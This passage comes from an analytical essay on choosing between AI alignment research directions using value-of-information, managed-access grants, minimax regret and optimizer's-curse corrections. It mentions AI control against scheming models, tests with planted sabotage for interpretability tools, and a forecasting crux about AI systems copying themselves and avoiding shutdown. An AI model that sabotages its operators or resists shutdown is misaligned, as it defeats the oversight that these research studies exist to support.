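| Chance that the other option is really better | 20% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

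Including nuclear war reverses the recommendation because it is much more likely than an asteroid impact in these simulations. Including it also makes the choice closer and the information five times as valuable. An analyst could make the same kind of mistake by studying AI control only as protection against scheming models and ignoring its use against ordinary software errors.

The $400 million is surprisingly high for a decision that is 99.9% certain. This is probably because the other option costs $1.8 trillion, so even a tiny chance that it is the better buy involves a great deal of money. Barrett assumes no budget constraint, so the analysis compares a $7.5 billion programme with one 240 times its size. Real funders can't choose between those two, and an alignment funder using this method would have to compare only options it could afford.

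Two of Barrett's other assumptions fit asteroids better than AI. He holds the annual probability of catastrophe constant for each option, but AI systems change every few months. He also treats an option's cost and its effect on risk as uncorrelated, but in alignment they are probably correlated, because if the problem turns out to be easy, solutions may be both cheaper and more effective.

Barrett's advice on where to start is more useful for alignment than his numbers. He suggests first covering every risk and option roughly, with wide ranges for each input, then using the value of information to decide which parts of the model to refine. A funder could do this for a dozen research directions in a few weeks and might find that most of the uncertain inputs don't affect the choice, as Claxton found with clopidogrel.

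### Which questions would change experts' minds?

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the closest anyone has come to measuring the value of information about AI risk. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events a year or two ahead) each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot.

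The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that will eventually have a definite yes or no. Eight superforecasters gave snap judgments on all 75, then spent longer on a shortlist. For each question, they estimated the chance of a yes and what a yes would do to their estimate of extinction risk. If c is the event, U is extinction, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and H is the initial uncertainty (entropy), each forecaster's score for a question is:

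[P(c) × D(U given c, U) + P(not c) × D(U given not c, U)] / H(U)

The score is the fraction of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score, as does a likely event that wouldn't change the forecast.

Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether, by 2050, AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts will judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger. The highest-scoring popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI will announce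 by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence.

That comparison is a little unfair to the popular questions, because their writers were not trying to predict extinction. A single forecaster can also strongly affect a question's average score. A question about AI systems stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money averaged 3.55%, but one forecaster's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That forecaster put the chance of the event at 0.5% and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half of the forecaster's total extinction risk came from this one event (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

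Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about which questions matter. The experts' top question, at 14.71%, was whether there will still be no AI system that is both generally capable and aligned by 2070. Superforecasters gave it 0.37%.

### A large change in belief can leave the decision alone

McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean how much an answer would change somebody's beliefs. Health economists use EVPI, which measures how much the answer would improve a decision. The two measures can give opposite rankings.

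Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, or 1,000 basis points. Direction X removes 0.4% of the risk, whatever its size, which here is the same 4 basis points as before. Direction Y still has a 30% chance of working, and removes 1% of the risk if it does.

The first is whether a serious AI incident will happen by 2030. There is a one in three chance that it will, in which case the risk is 20%, and otherwise it is 5%. The answer would remove about 8% of the funder's uncertainty about catastrophe, more than any question in the study did for the superforecasters. But it has no effect on the choice:

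After an incident: X removes 8 basis points, and Y is expected to remove 6

After no incident: X removes 2 basis points, and Y is expected to remove 1.5

The funder picks X in both cases, so for this decision the answer is worth nothing.

The second question is whether Y works. If it does, the funder backs Y and the risk falls to 9.90%. If not, the funder backs X and the risk falls to 9.96%. The answer barely changes the estimated probability of catastrophe and removes only about 0.0001% of the uncertainty, but knowing it before choosing lowers the expected risk by 1.8 basis points.

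The first question could still matter for other decisions. A funder that learned the risk was 20% might double its whole budget, and a government might restrict AI development. So the researchers' questions may be useful for deciding how worried to be, but much less useful for dividing money between interpretability and control.

Conditional forecasts also mix the evidence an event provides about a risk with the event's effect on that risk, and a funder needs to keep the two apart. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if there was a "warning shot" than if there wasn't. Such an incident would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute's researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in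 another of their studies, a similar group said warning shots with many deaths would lower their estimate of the risk, mostly because of the reaction.

A funder could adapt the method by also asking forecasters, after each question, to estimate how much X and Y would each reduce the risk if the answer were yes and if it were no. The analyst could then calculate how often the answer would change the funder's choice, and how many basis points of extra risk reduction the change would bring. This would add work to an already demanding process. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to score questions, and forecasters often gave mathematically inconsistent conditional probabilities.

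### Who would act on the answer?

In the example, the risk falls once the funder learns that Y works and pays for it, but in practice an AI company also has to use the result. Suppose X needs no cooperation from companies, but there is only a 50% chance that they will adopt Y. A working Y is then worth 5 basis points instead of 10, and the value of finding out whether it works falls from 1.8 to 0.3 × (5 − 4) = 0.3. If the chance of adoption is 40% or less, the information is worth nothing to the funder.

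A company might value the same study more because it can decide for itself whether to adopt Y. If it is already inclined to, it only needs to know whether Y works. A government has different choices, such as whether to allow the release of a model. A test that shows the model is dangerous could be extremely valuable to a government that would block the release, but useless if the government has no power to do so. The analyst therefore has to name the decision-maker before calculating the value of information.

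Evidence sometimes doesn't reach the people who could use it. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, which are useful to funders and governments. But outsiders who wanted to know which safety work was falling behind would have less evidence than Anthropic's managers.

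Barrett acknowledges that no single well-funded actor has reducing catastrophic risk as its main objective, but he hopes a credible analysis could still influence many separate actors. Seth Baum, his co-founder at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), is more cautious. In GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Baum writes that people in the field, himself included, often spend too much time on analysis and too little with decision-makers, and that analysis nobody uses may be a waste of money. He recommends finding an audience first and working in stages, so a small early analysis can show whether a bigger one is worthwhile. Having an audience is necessary but may not be enough, since the British VOI pilots had one and still didn't change any funding decisions.

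### How long will the decision stay open?

A study has no value if its results arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. In alignment, that decision may come soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, roughly meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

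Their forecasts have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected superhuman AI researchers soonest, gave them a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, the whole group put the chance for 2027 above 50%.

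The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4% even in the forecasters' most aggressive model. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

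The group has overestimated the pace of progress before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. A funder might reasonably put the deadline somewhat later than the group does, but it should not plan as if it had a decade.

Suppose the choice between X and Y is equally likely to close at any point in the next 24 months. The funder supports X in the meantime and can switch without loss until then. Y has a 30% chance of working:

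| Study | Value if in time | Chance of being in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, takes 3 months | 0.88 | 87.5% | 0.77 |
| Perfect, takes 6 months | 1.8 | 75% | 1.35 |
| Perfect, takes 18 months | 1.8 | 25% | 0.45 |

The rough three-month study is worth more than the perfect 18-month one. At $50 million per basis point, the slow study is worth about $22 million, so it would not be worth funding if it cost $30 million. If the deadline could fall at any time in the next five years, the slow study would have a 70% chance of finishing in time and would be worth $63 million. Two funders who differ only in their timelines could therefore disagree about whether to fund it.

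A company with thousands of superhuman AI researchers would still have to choose which directions they should work on, and evidence that a direction works might be more valuable then than now. But the company, not the funder, would probably make that choice, so a funder who had paid for the evidence would need to have delivered it in a form the company could use. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would also give slow studies more time.

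### When AI does the research

AI can also make studies faster and cheaper. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a test of this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

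The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that Claude's gains vanished in production. That matters for a funder's calculation because the high score was weaker evidence of real-world usefulness than it seemed. The task was also unusually suitable because, according to Anthropic's technical write-up, researchers can grade the outcome automatically, which they cannot do for most alignment research today.

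Some ideas that are unlikely to work are worth testing if the tests are cheap. When Y has a 3% chance of working, perfect information about it is worth $9 million, so a $10 million study would lose money. If AI agents could run a study for $18,000, accuracy would matter much more than cost. A single run that is right 80% of the time would still be worth nothing, because its result couldn't change the decision. But if three such independent runs all indicate that Y works, its chance of working rises from 3% to about 66%, and the funder should switch to Y. The three runs together cost $54,000 and are worth about 0.06 basis points, or $3 million.

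The runs would have to make independent mistakes, but three copies of the same model working on the same test may not. If the test rewards something that fails in production, all three will probably find it. A funder might do better to spend some of the savings on a different kind of test, or on people to check the results.

Costs are also likely to fall unevenly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take people years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the limit is more like hours or days. This favours alignment work on training methods with a clear score over work such as judging whether an explanation of a model's reasoning is correct. Ranking studies by net value will therefore push money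 towards questions whose answers AI can grade.

Falling costs can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a study that would settle whether Y works takes almost no time, and costs $10 million today or $1 million in a year. With the same 24-month window, there is a 50% chance that the decision will still be open in a year, and the funder pays for the later study only if it is:

Y has a 30% chance of working: $80 million if studied now, $44.5 million if studied in a year

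Y has a 3% chance of working: −$1 million if studied now, $4 million if studied in a year

The funder should study the promising version of Y immediately and leave the long shot until next year.

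## What can a funder do when experts cannot agree on the probabilities?

In the earlier examples, direction Y had a 30% chance of working, and a funder who believed 3% instead would often have chosen differently. Health economists have ways to handle a number they don't know, but these work less well when experts disagree about how the whole system behaves.

In the semaglutide appraisal, the SELECT trial could not show exactly how much the drug reduces cardiovascular risk. This is parameter uncertainty, which a larger trial would reduce. Novo Nordisk and NICE's reviewers also disagreed about how to model people who stop the injections. This is structural uncertainty, which concerns how to build the model rather than which number to put into it.

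Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Novo Nordisk and the reviewers could at least consult the same large trial. People who disagree about whether advanced AI will develop goals that lead to human extinction have no record of such systems to consult.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether more discussion would help. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 tournament. Because the researchers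 chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. Participants argued on a forum. Every two weeks they also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarise the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

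Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the response of governments and the public to AI as the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. In the larger 2022 tournament, neither side materially moved the other in four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

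The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers collected quick forecasts on 33. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. If it did, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But for a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

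Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A funder who accepts the later date has good reason to save money for research that nobody can do yet.

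The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. If a funder pays for a study that would settle one group's doubts, the other group may therefore not care about the result.

### What an average hides

Suppose a funder is choosing between two directions that cost the same. Direction A would remove 0.5% of the existential risk from AI, whatever its size. If the concerned group is right and the risk is 20%, that is 10 basis points. If the skeptics are right and the risk is 0.12%, it is only 0.06, or roughly zero. Direction B protects against people misusing AI to cause smaller disasters, which the groups disagree about less. The funder counts those disasters on the same scale:

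| | World 1: the risk is 20% | World 2: the risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 10 | 0 |
| Direction B | 4 | 3 |

If p is the probability of world 1, the expected benefits are:

A: 10p

B: 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

A is better if p is more than one third.

The funder could average the two risk estimates, but its choice between A and B would then depend on a statistical convention about which average to use. The simple average is about 10%, at which A removes 5 basis points and B removes 3.5, so A is better. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a risk of about 1.7%. At that risk, A removes less than 1 basis point, and B is better.

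The simple average also assumes that each group is equally likely to be right, which is itself in dispute. A funder who gives the concerned group only a 20% chance of being right should choose B, but the 10% figure alone does not show this.

Averaging also makes further research look pointless, because a funder who treats the risk as simply 10% has nothing left to find out. But suppose each world has a 50% chance. A then has an expected benefit of 5 basis points, while a funder who knew which world was real would get 10 in world 1 and 3 in world 2, or 6.5 on average. The information is worth the difference of 1.5 basis points, or $75 million at the earlier threshold of $50 million per basis point. Unfortunately, the adversarial collaboration suggests that little of this information will be available by 2030.

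### How health economists handle weak evidence

Analysts handle parameter uncertainty with probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They draw random values for the inputs from probability distributions, as they do to calculate EVPI, and count how often the treatment is cost-effective. NICE wants these distributions to reflect the available evidence, and the results to show the chance that a recommendation would be wrong.

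Random draws don't help much if the model itself is wrong, so NICE also asks for scenario analysis, in which analysts rerun the model under different plausible assumptions. They can combine the scenarios by assigning each a probability, but must document where the probabilities came from. Analysts can also report the switching value, the value of an input at which the decision would change. In the example, the switching value of p is one third. This is more useful to a funder than an average because experts can argue about whether p is above or below it.

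When data are missing, analysts can use structured expert elicitation. In one protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator first asks each expert privately for a plausible range and a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The experts then compare their answers and discuss their reasons. Finally, they try to agree on the probability distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. In a Delphi survey, by contrast, experts usually answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own.

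A careful survey protocol can still produce an uninformative average. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%. A funder would want to know how the individual estimates were spread, because a mean of 10% could come from experts who all say 10%, or from a fifth who say 50% and the rest who say zero.

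The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. The 2022 tournament offers a similar test, because 38 of its questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the domain experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

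That is a reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. Cooke's weights would therefore do little to help a funder choose between 20% and 0.12%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration proposed judging arguments by whether they persuade people with good forecasting records, since an argument that doesn't is probably weak. This is somewhat reasonable, but those people earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years.

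### Paying while the evidence comes in

A health system can also pay for a treatment provisionally, either only for patients who join a study ("only in research") or for everyone eligible ("managed access").

NICE used managed access in 2017 for olaratumab, a drug for a rare cancer, advanced soft tissue sarcoma. The evidence came from one small trial. According to Tikhonova, the manufacturer's model gave an ICER of £46,000 to £47,000 per QALY and a 54% chance that the drug was cost-effective at the £50,000 threshold then used for end-of-life treatments. The reviewers' model gave about £60,000 and 21%. Each percentage came from a probabilistic analysis, but neither analysis accounted for the chance that the other model was better.

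NICE thought £60,000 was more plausible, which was too high for routine funding. It paid for olaratumab through the Cancer Drugs Fund on the condition that the manufacturer supply results from ANNOUNCE, a larger trial already under way. ESMO's *NICE issues technology appraisal guidance on olaratumab in combination with doxorubicin* adds that the NHS would also collect data on survival and on how long patients stayed on the drug.

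ANNOUNCE found no benefit from adding olaratumab to standard chemotherapy. ESMO's *The results of the ANNOUNCE study* reports that patients who took the combination survived for a median of 20.4 months, compared with 19.8 months for those who took chemotherapy with a placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.05, if anything slightly favouring the placebo. In *Lartruvo▼ (olaratumab)*, the UK government told doctors not to start any new patients on the drug, and NICE withdrew its guidance. The NHS had already paid for the drug for some patients, but had arranged in advance to find out whether it worked.

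Such clear failures are unusual. *Bridging the Uncertainty*, by Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa, covers 24 drugs that NICE reappraised between February 2022 and March 2025, after a period in the Cancer Drugs Fund. NICE approved 23 of them, five for a narrower use. The manufacturers claimed about the same QALY gains at reappraisal as at entry to the Fund, and substantial uncertainty remained for all but five drugs. The median time from entry to routine funding was 43.6 months.

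The high approval rate could mean that NICE is good at spotting promising drugs, or that committees find it hard to take away a drug that patients are already using. Either way, the extra data rarely reversed an approval. NICE has also acknowledged that it had no consistent approach to using one of the main datasets it collects during managed access.

### Alignment grants with review points

Suppose a funder is considering a $60 million grant to a team that builds interpretability tools for detecting sabotage by AI models. The funder could copy the olaratumab arrangement by committing $20 million for the first year and writing down four things before paying it:

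- the main doubt, such as whether the tools catch sabotage that cheaper monitors miss
- the test that will address it
- who will run the test
- the result that would justify the other $40 million

Somebody outside the team should plant the sabotage and score the results. At the end of the year, the funder should decide whether to renew the grant, with no presumption that it will continue. The health minister Merron told Parliament in *Cancer* (2026) that NICE likewise fully reappraises a treatment when managed access ends.

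The alignment version would be harder to run. ANNOUNCE measured survival, whereas a test with planted sabotage measures a surrogate for how a model behaves when it is really working against its operators. The funder would probably also have to pay for the test, and could not wait 43.6 months for the result if the forecasts of very powerful AI in 2027 are even roughly right. Researchers who might lose their jobs in a year may also leave, or avoid ambitious ideas that would look bad at the review. Guaranteeing them several months' pay after a negative decision would reduce that problem.

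A review can show whether the tools work, but not whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%. A funder should therefore choose tests that would change its mind about a research direction even if experts still disagree about the risk.

### Minimising the largest regret

A funder who has no idea how likely world 1 is can use the minimax regret rule, which needs no probabilities. Regret is how much less the funder gets than it would have got from the best choice for the actual world. In world 1, choosing B has a regret of 10 − 4 = 6. In world 2, choosing A has a regret of 3 − 0 = 3. Under the rule, the funder chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

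If benefits are proportional to money and the funder can split its budget, with a share a going to direction A, then:

Regret in world 1: 6(1 − a)

Regret in world 2: 3a

The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at a = 2/3.

| Share of budget in A | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
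| Half | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The split produces 8 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, so the funder is never more than 2 short of the best result. However, its expected benefit can be lower than that of funding A or B alone. If world 1 has a 50% chance, the split has an expected benefit of 4.5, compared with 5 for A alone. If world 1 has a 10% chance, the figures are 1.7 for the split and 3.1 for B alone.

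### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, also starts without agreed probabilities. The analyst tests a plan under many combinations of assumptions and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The decision-maker then considers how believable those conditions are and whether a different plan would cope with them.

Suppose the funder considers a plan good enough if its regret is no more than 2.5 in either world. The analyst varies two of the four numbers in the example, A's benefit in world 1 (originally 10) and B's benefit in world 2 (originally 3). As long as A remains at least as good as B in world 1, the results are:

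| Plan | Good enough if |
|---|---|
| Everything in A | B's benefit in world 2 is at most 2.5 |
| Everything in B | A's benefit in world 1 is at most 6.5 |
| Two thirds in A | A's benefit in world 1 is at most 11.5, and B's in world 2 is at most 3.75 |

Only the split meets the standard with the original numbers, and it still does with moderate errors in both. A real analysis would use a computer to vary dozens of inputs at once, but it would produce the same kind of result.

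The analyst can also test plans that change over time. Suppose the funder spends half its budget on the two-thirds split, learns at a review which world is real, and puts the rest into the better direction. In world 1 it gets 4 from the first half and 5 from the second, and in world 2 it gets 0.5 and then 1.5. The regret is 1 in either world, so the review halves the largest regret. If the review can't distinguish the two worlds, the funder continues with the split and the largest regret is still 2.

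### Are the probabilities hidden in the scenarios?

Critics object that these rules only appear to avoid probabilities, because somebody has to decide which worlds to include, and leaving a world out treats it as impossible. Including a world can determine the decision, however unlikely that world is. Suppose someone adds a third world in which A yields 0 and B yields 12. The minimax regret rule now puts one third of the budget in A instead of two thirds, whether the new world has a 30% chance or a one in a million chance.

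Adding an option that the funder rejects can also change which of the others it picks under this rule. A funder who has to choose a single direction would pick A, whose largest regret is 3, over B, whose largest regret is 6. Suppose a direction C becomes available, yielding 0 in world 1 and 9 in world 2. The largest regrets become 9 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so the funder now picks B.

Defenders of robust decision making can reply that expected-value calculations also depend on the choice of scenarios, since an analyst who forgets a scenario in effect gives it a probability of zero. In robust decision making, the analyst at least reports the conditions under which a plan fails, so others can see what was considered and add what is missing. The remaining question is also easier, because people who may never agree on the value of p might still agree that it is above one third.

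The reply works better for robust decision making than for minimax regret. A funder who uses a few hand-picked worlds to set an exact budget share has implicitly made a judgement about probability. In the original example, the two-thirds split maximises expected benefit only if p is exactly one third, and even then funding only A or only B would do just as well. Using the same worlds to find where a plan fails is more defensible. Even so, the concerned group and the skeptics would probably disagree about whether p is above or below one third, so the funder would have to make its own judgement.

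### What if nobody can know the long-run effects?

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than disagreement. James Lenman has argued that an action's effects spread so far into the future that we have no idea whether they are good or bad overall. Hilary Greaves replies that this ignorance is often harmless. Helping somebody across a road may change which people are born centuries later, but we have no more reason to expect bad effects than good ones, so the two possibilities cancel out. She is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are serious reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them.

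Alignment research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also hasten one by making AI more profitable, or help a dictator keep control of a powerful system. A funder who cannot weigh these effects may not know whether alignment research is worth funding at all.

Ranking directions within the field is easier because they share some unknowns. Suppose A and B would train the same number of researchers, some of whom will later help AI companies build more dangerous systems. If the total effect of that training is an unknown U, then A is worth 10 + U in world 1 and B is worth 4 + U, so A is better by 6 whatever U is. Nobody knows how good the long-run future will be if humanity survives, either. But if each basis point is worth V, then A is worth 10V and B is worth 4V, so A ranks first as long as V is positive.

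The unknowns don't cancel if the directions have different side effects. Suppose companies would use the results of A, but not those of B, to build more capable products. B becomes the better choice in world 1 if the faster progress in capabilities adds more than 6 basis points of risk. A funder who cannot say whether it would add 1 basis point or 20 cannot rank the two.

Vague probabilities cause the same problem. A's expected lead over B is 9p − 3. If the funder can say only that p is between 10% and 60%, the lead is between −2.1 and +2.4, so neither direction is clearly better. But suppose another team offers a weaker version of A that yields 8 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, at the same cost. The original A is better at every value of p above zero, so the funder can choose between the two teams without deciding whether the concerned group or the skeptics are right.

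## What happens to a ranking when a few projects produce most of the value?

In most of the examples so far, the directions' benefits differed by a factor of ten or less. The best alignment projects may be thousands of times as valuable as typical ones. If so, the estimate of a direction's average value can depend mostly on a guess about projects nobody has seen, and the top-ranked direction is probably worse than it looks.

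### Heavy tails and infinite averages

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large outcomes account for much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the least valuable project is worth 1, the chance that a project is worth more than x is:

P(value > x) = 1 / x^α

The number α is called the tail coefficient, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is α / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

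Real projects don't have infinite value, because research cannot remove more risk than there is. But somebody has to decide where the limit lies:

| α | Projects worth more than 100 | Mean if no project can exceed 1,000 | Mean if no project can exceed 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 62 | 1,999 |

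If the least valuable project removes 0.001 basis points of risk, the first limit is 1 basis point and the second is 1,000, enough to eliminate a 10% risk. The choice of limit makes no practical difference when α is 2 or 3, but it changes the mean by a factor of 32 when α is 0.5.

EVPI has the same problem because it is also an average. For a project that the funder would otherwise reject, it equals the project's average value with every negative outcome counted as zero. If α is 1 or less and the project's value has no upper limit, that average is infinite, so the formula would justify a study at any price.

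A computer simulation can hide this. When α is 1 and the limit is 1,000,000, projects worth more than 10,000 account for 38% of the mean, but a random sample of 10,000 projects will contain only one of them on average. Repeating the calculation with several limits is safer. If the order of the studies changes with the limit, the analyst cannot use EVPI to decide which to fund.

### How skewed is the value of research?

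Research outcomes in other fields are very skewed. In *How popular is your paper?* (1998), Sidney Redner examined citations to 783,339 papers published in 1981 and found a tail coefficient of about 2. In *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (2000), Scherer and Harhoff examined eight datasets on inventions, including patents and new drugs, and found that the top 10% produced between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the dataset. For global health, Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) reports that the best of 108 interventions was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median.

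For alignment research, the evidence is mostly judgment, such as the 6,000-fold range of QARYs per dollar in the CAIS models and forecasters' comparisons of AI safety grants from 2018.

These figures describe how widely estimates vary, and some of that variation comes from errors in the estimates. Suppose ten directions are equally good, but each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest estimate will typically be about 1,200 times the lowest. A thousandfold spread in expert estimates is therefore compatible with no real differences between directions. Alignment research is probably heavy-tailed, since most research is, but nobody has measured its tail coefficient.

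### Why the top estimate is usually too high

In the same example, somebody who picks the direction with the highest estimate will be disappointed. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the one that comes first probably got there through a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this problem its name. The overestimate grows with the number of options:

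| Equally good directions | Average overestimate of the top one, in orders of magnitude | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 110 |

With ten directions, a direction that appears to cost $10 million per basis point may really cost $350 million, far above the earlier $50 million threshold.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate is never underestimated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero.

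The overestimate is largest when all the options are equally good. It shrinks when some are better, because those are more likely to come first on merit, but it shrinks less than Smith and Winkler originally thought. With three options, each one standard deviation better than the next, they first put the average overestimate at 0.22 standard deviations, which their 2007 correction raised to 0.54. In the alignment example, that means three directions, each ten times as good as the next. The funder would pick the best one 73% of the time and overestimate its choice by a factor of about 3.5.

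The problem is smaller when the estimates for different directions share the same errors. An analyst who sets the total risk from AI too high will overrate both interpretability and AI control, but this doesn't help either one rank first by luck. Errors specific to one direction, such as an overoptimistic guess about whether companies will adopt its results, do distort the ranking.

A statistics blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), emphasises that the curse makes the decision-maker overestimate the value of the chosen option, even if the choice is correct. If all ten estimates are equally unreliable, the top direction is still the best bet. The funder goes wrong when it compares the top estimate with a threshold, or when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

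### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before the analysis. If values and errors both follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, then:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, w is 1/2. A direction estimated at 100 times the average is two orders of magnitude above it. The correction halves that to one, so the direction is probably about 10 times as good as the average.

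If every estimate has the same error variance, this correction leaves the order unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to pick the right option or to know how good it is. But the order can change when the errors differ. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and a funder compares a practical direction with a speculative one:

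| | Practical | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, as a multiple of the typical direction | 100 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 order of magnitude | 2 orders of magnitude |
| w | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Corrected estimate (median) | 10 | 4 |
| Expected value | 38 | 33 |

The speculative direction's estimate is ten times as high, but the direction comes second after correction because such an unreliable estimate is weak evidence of its value.

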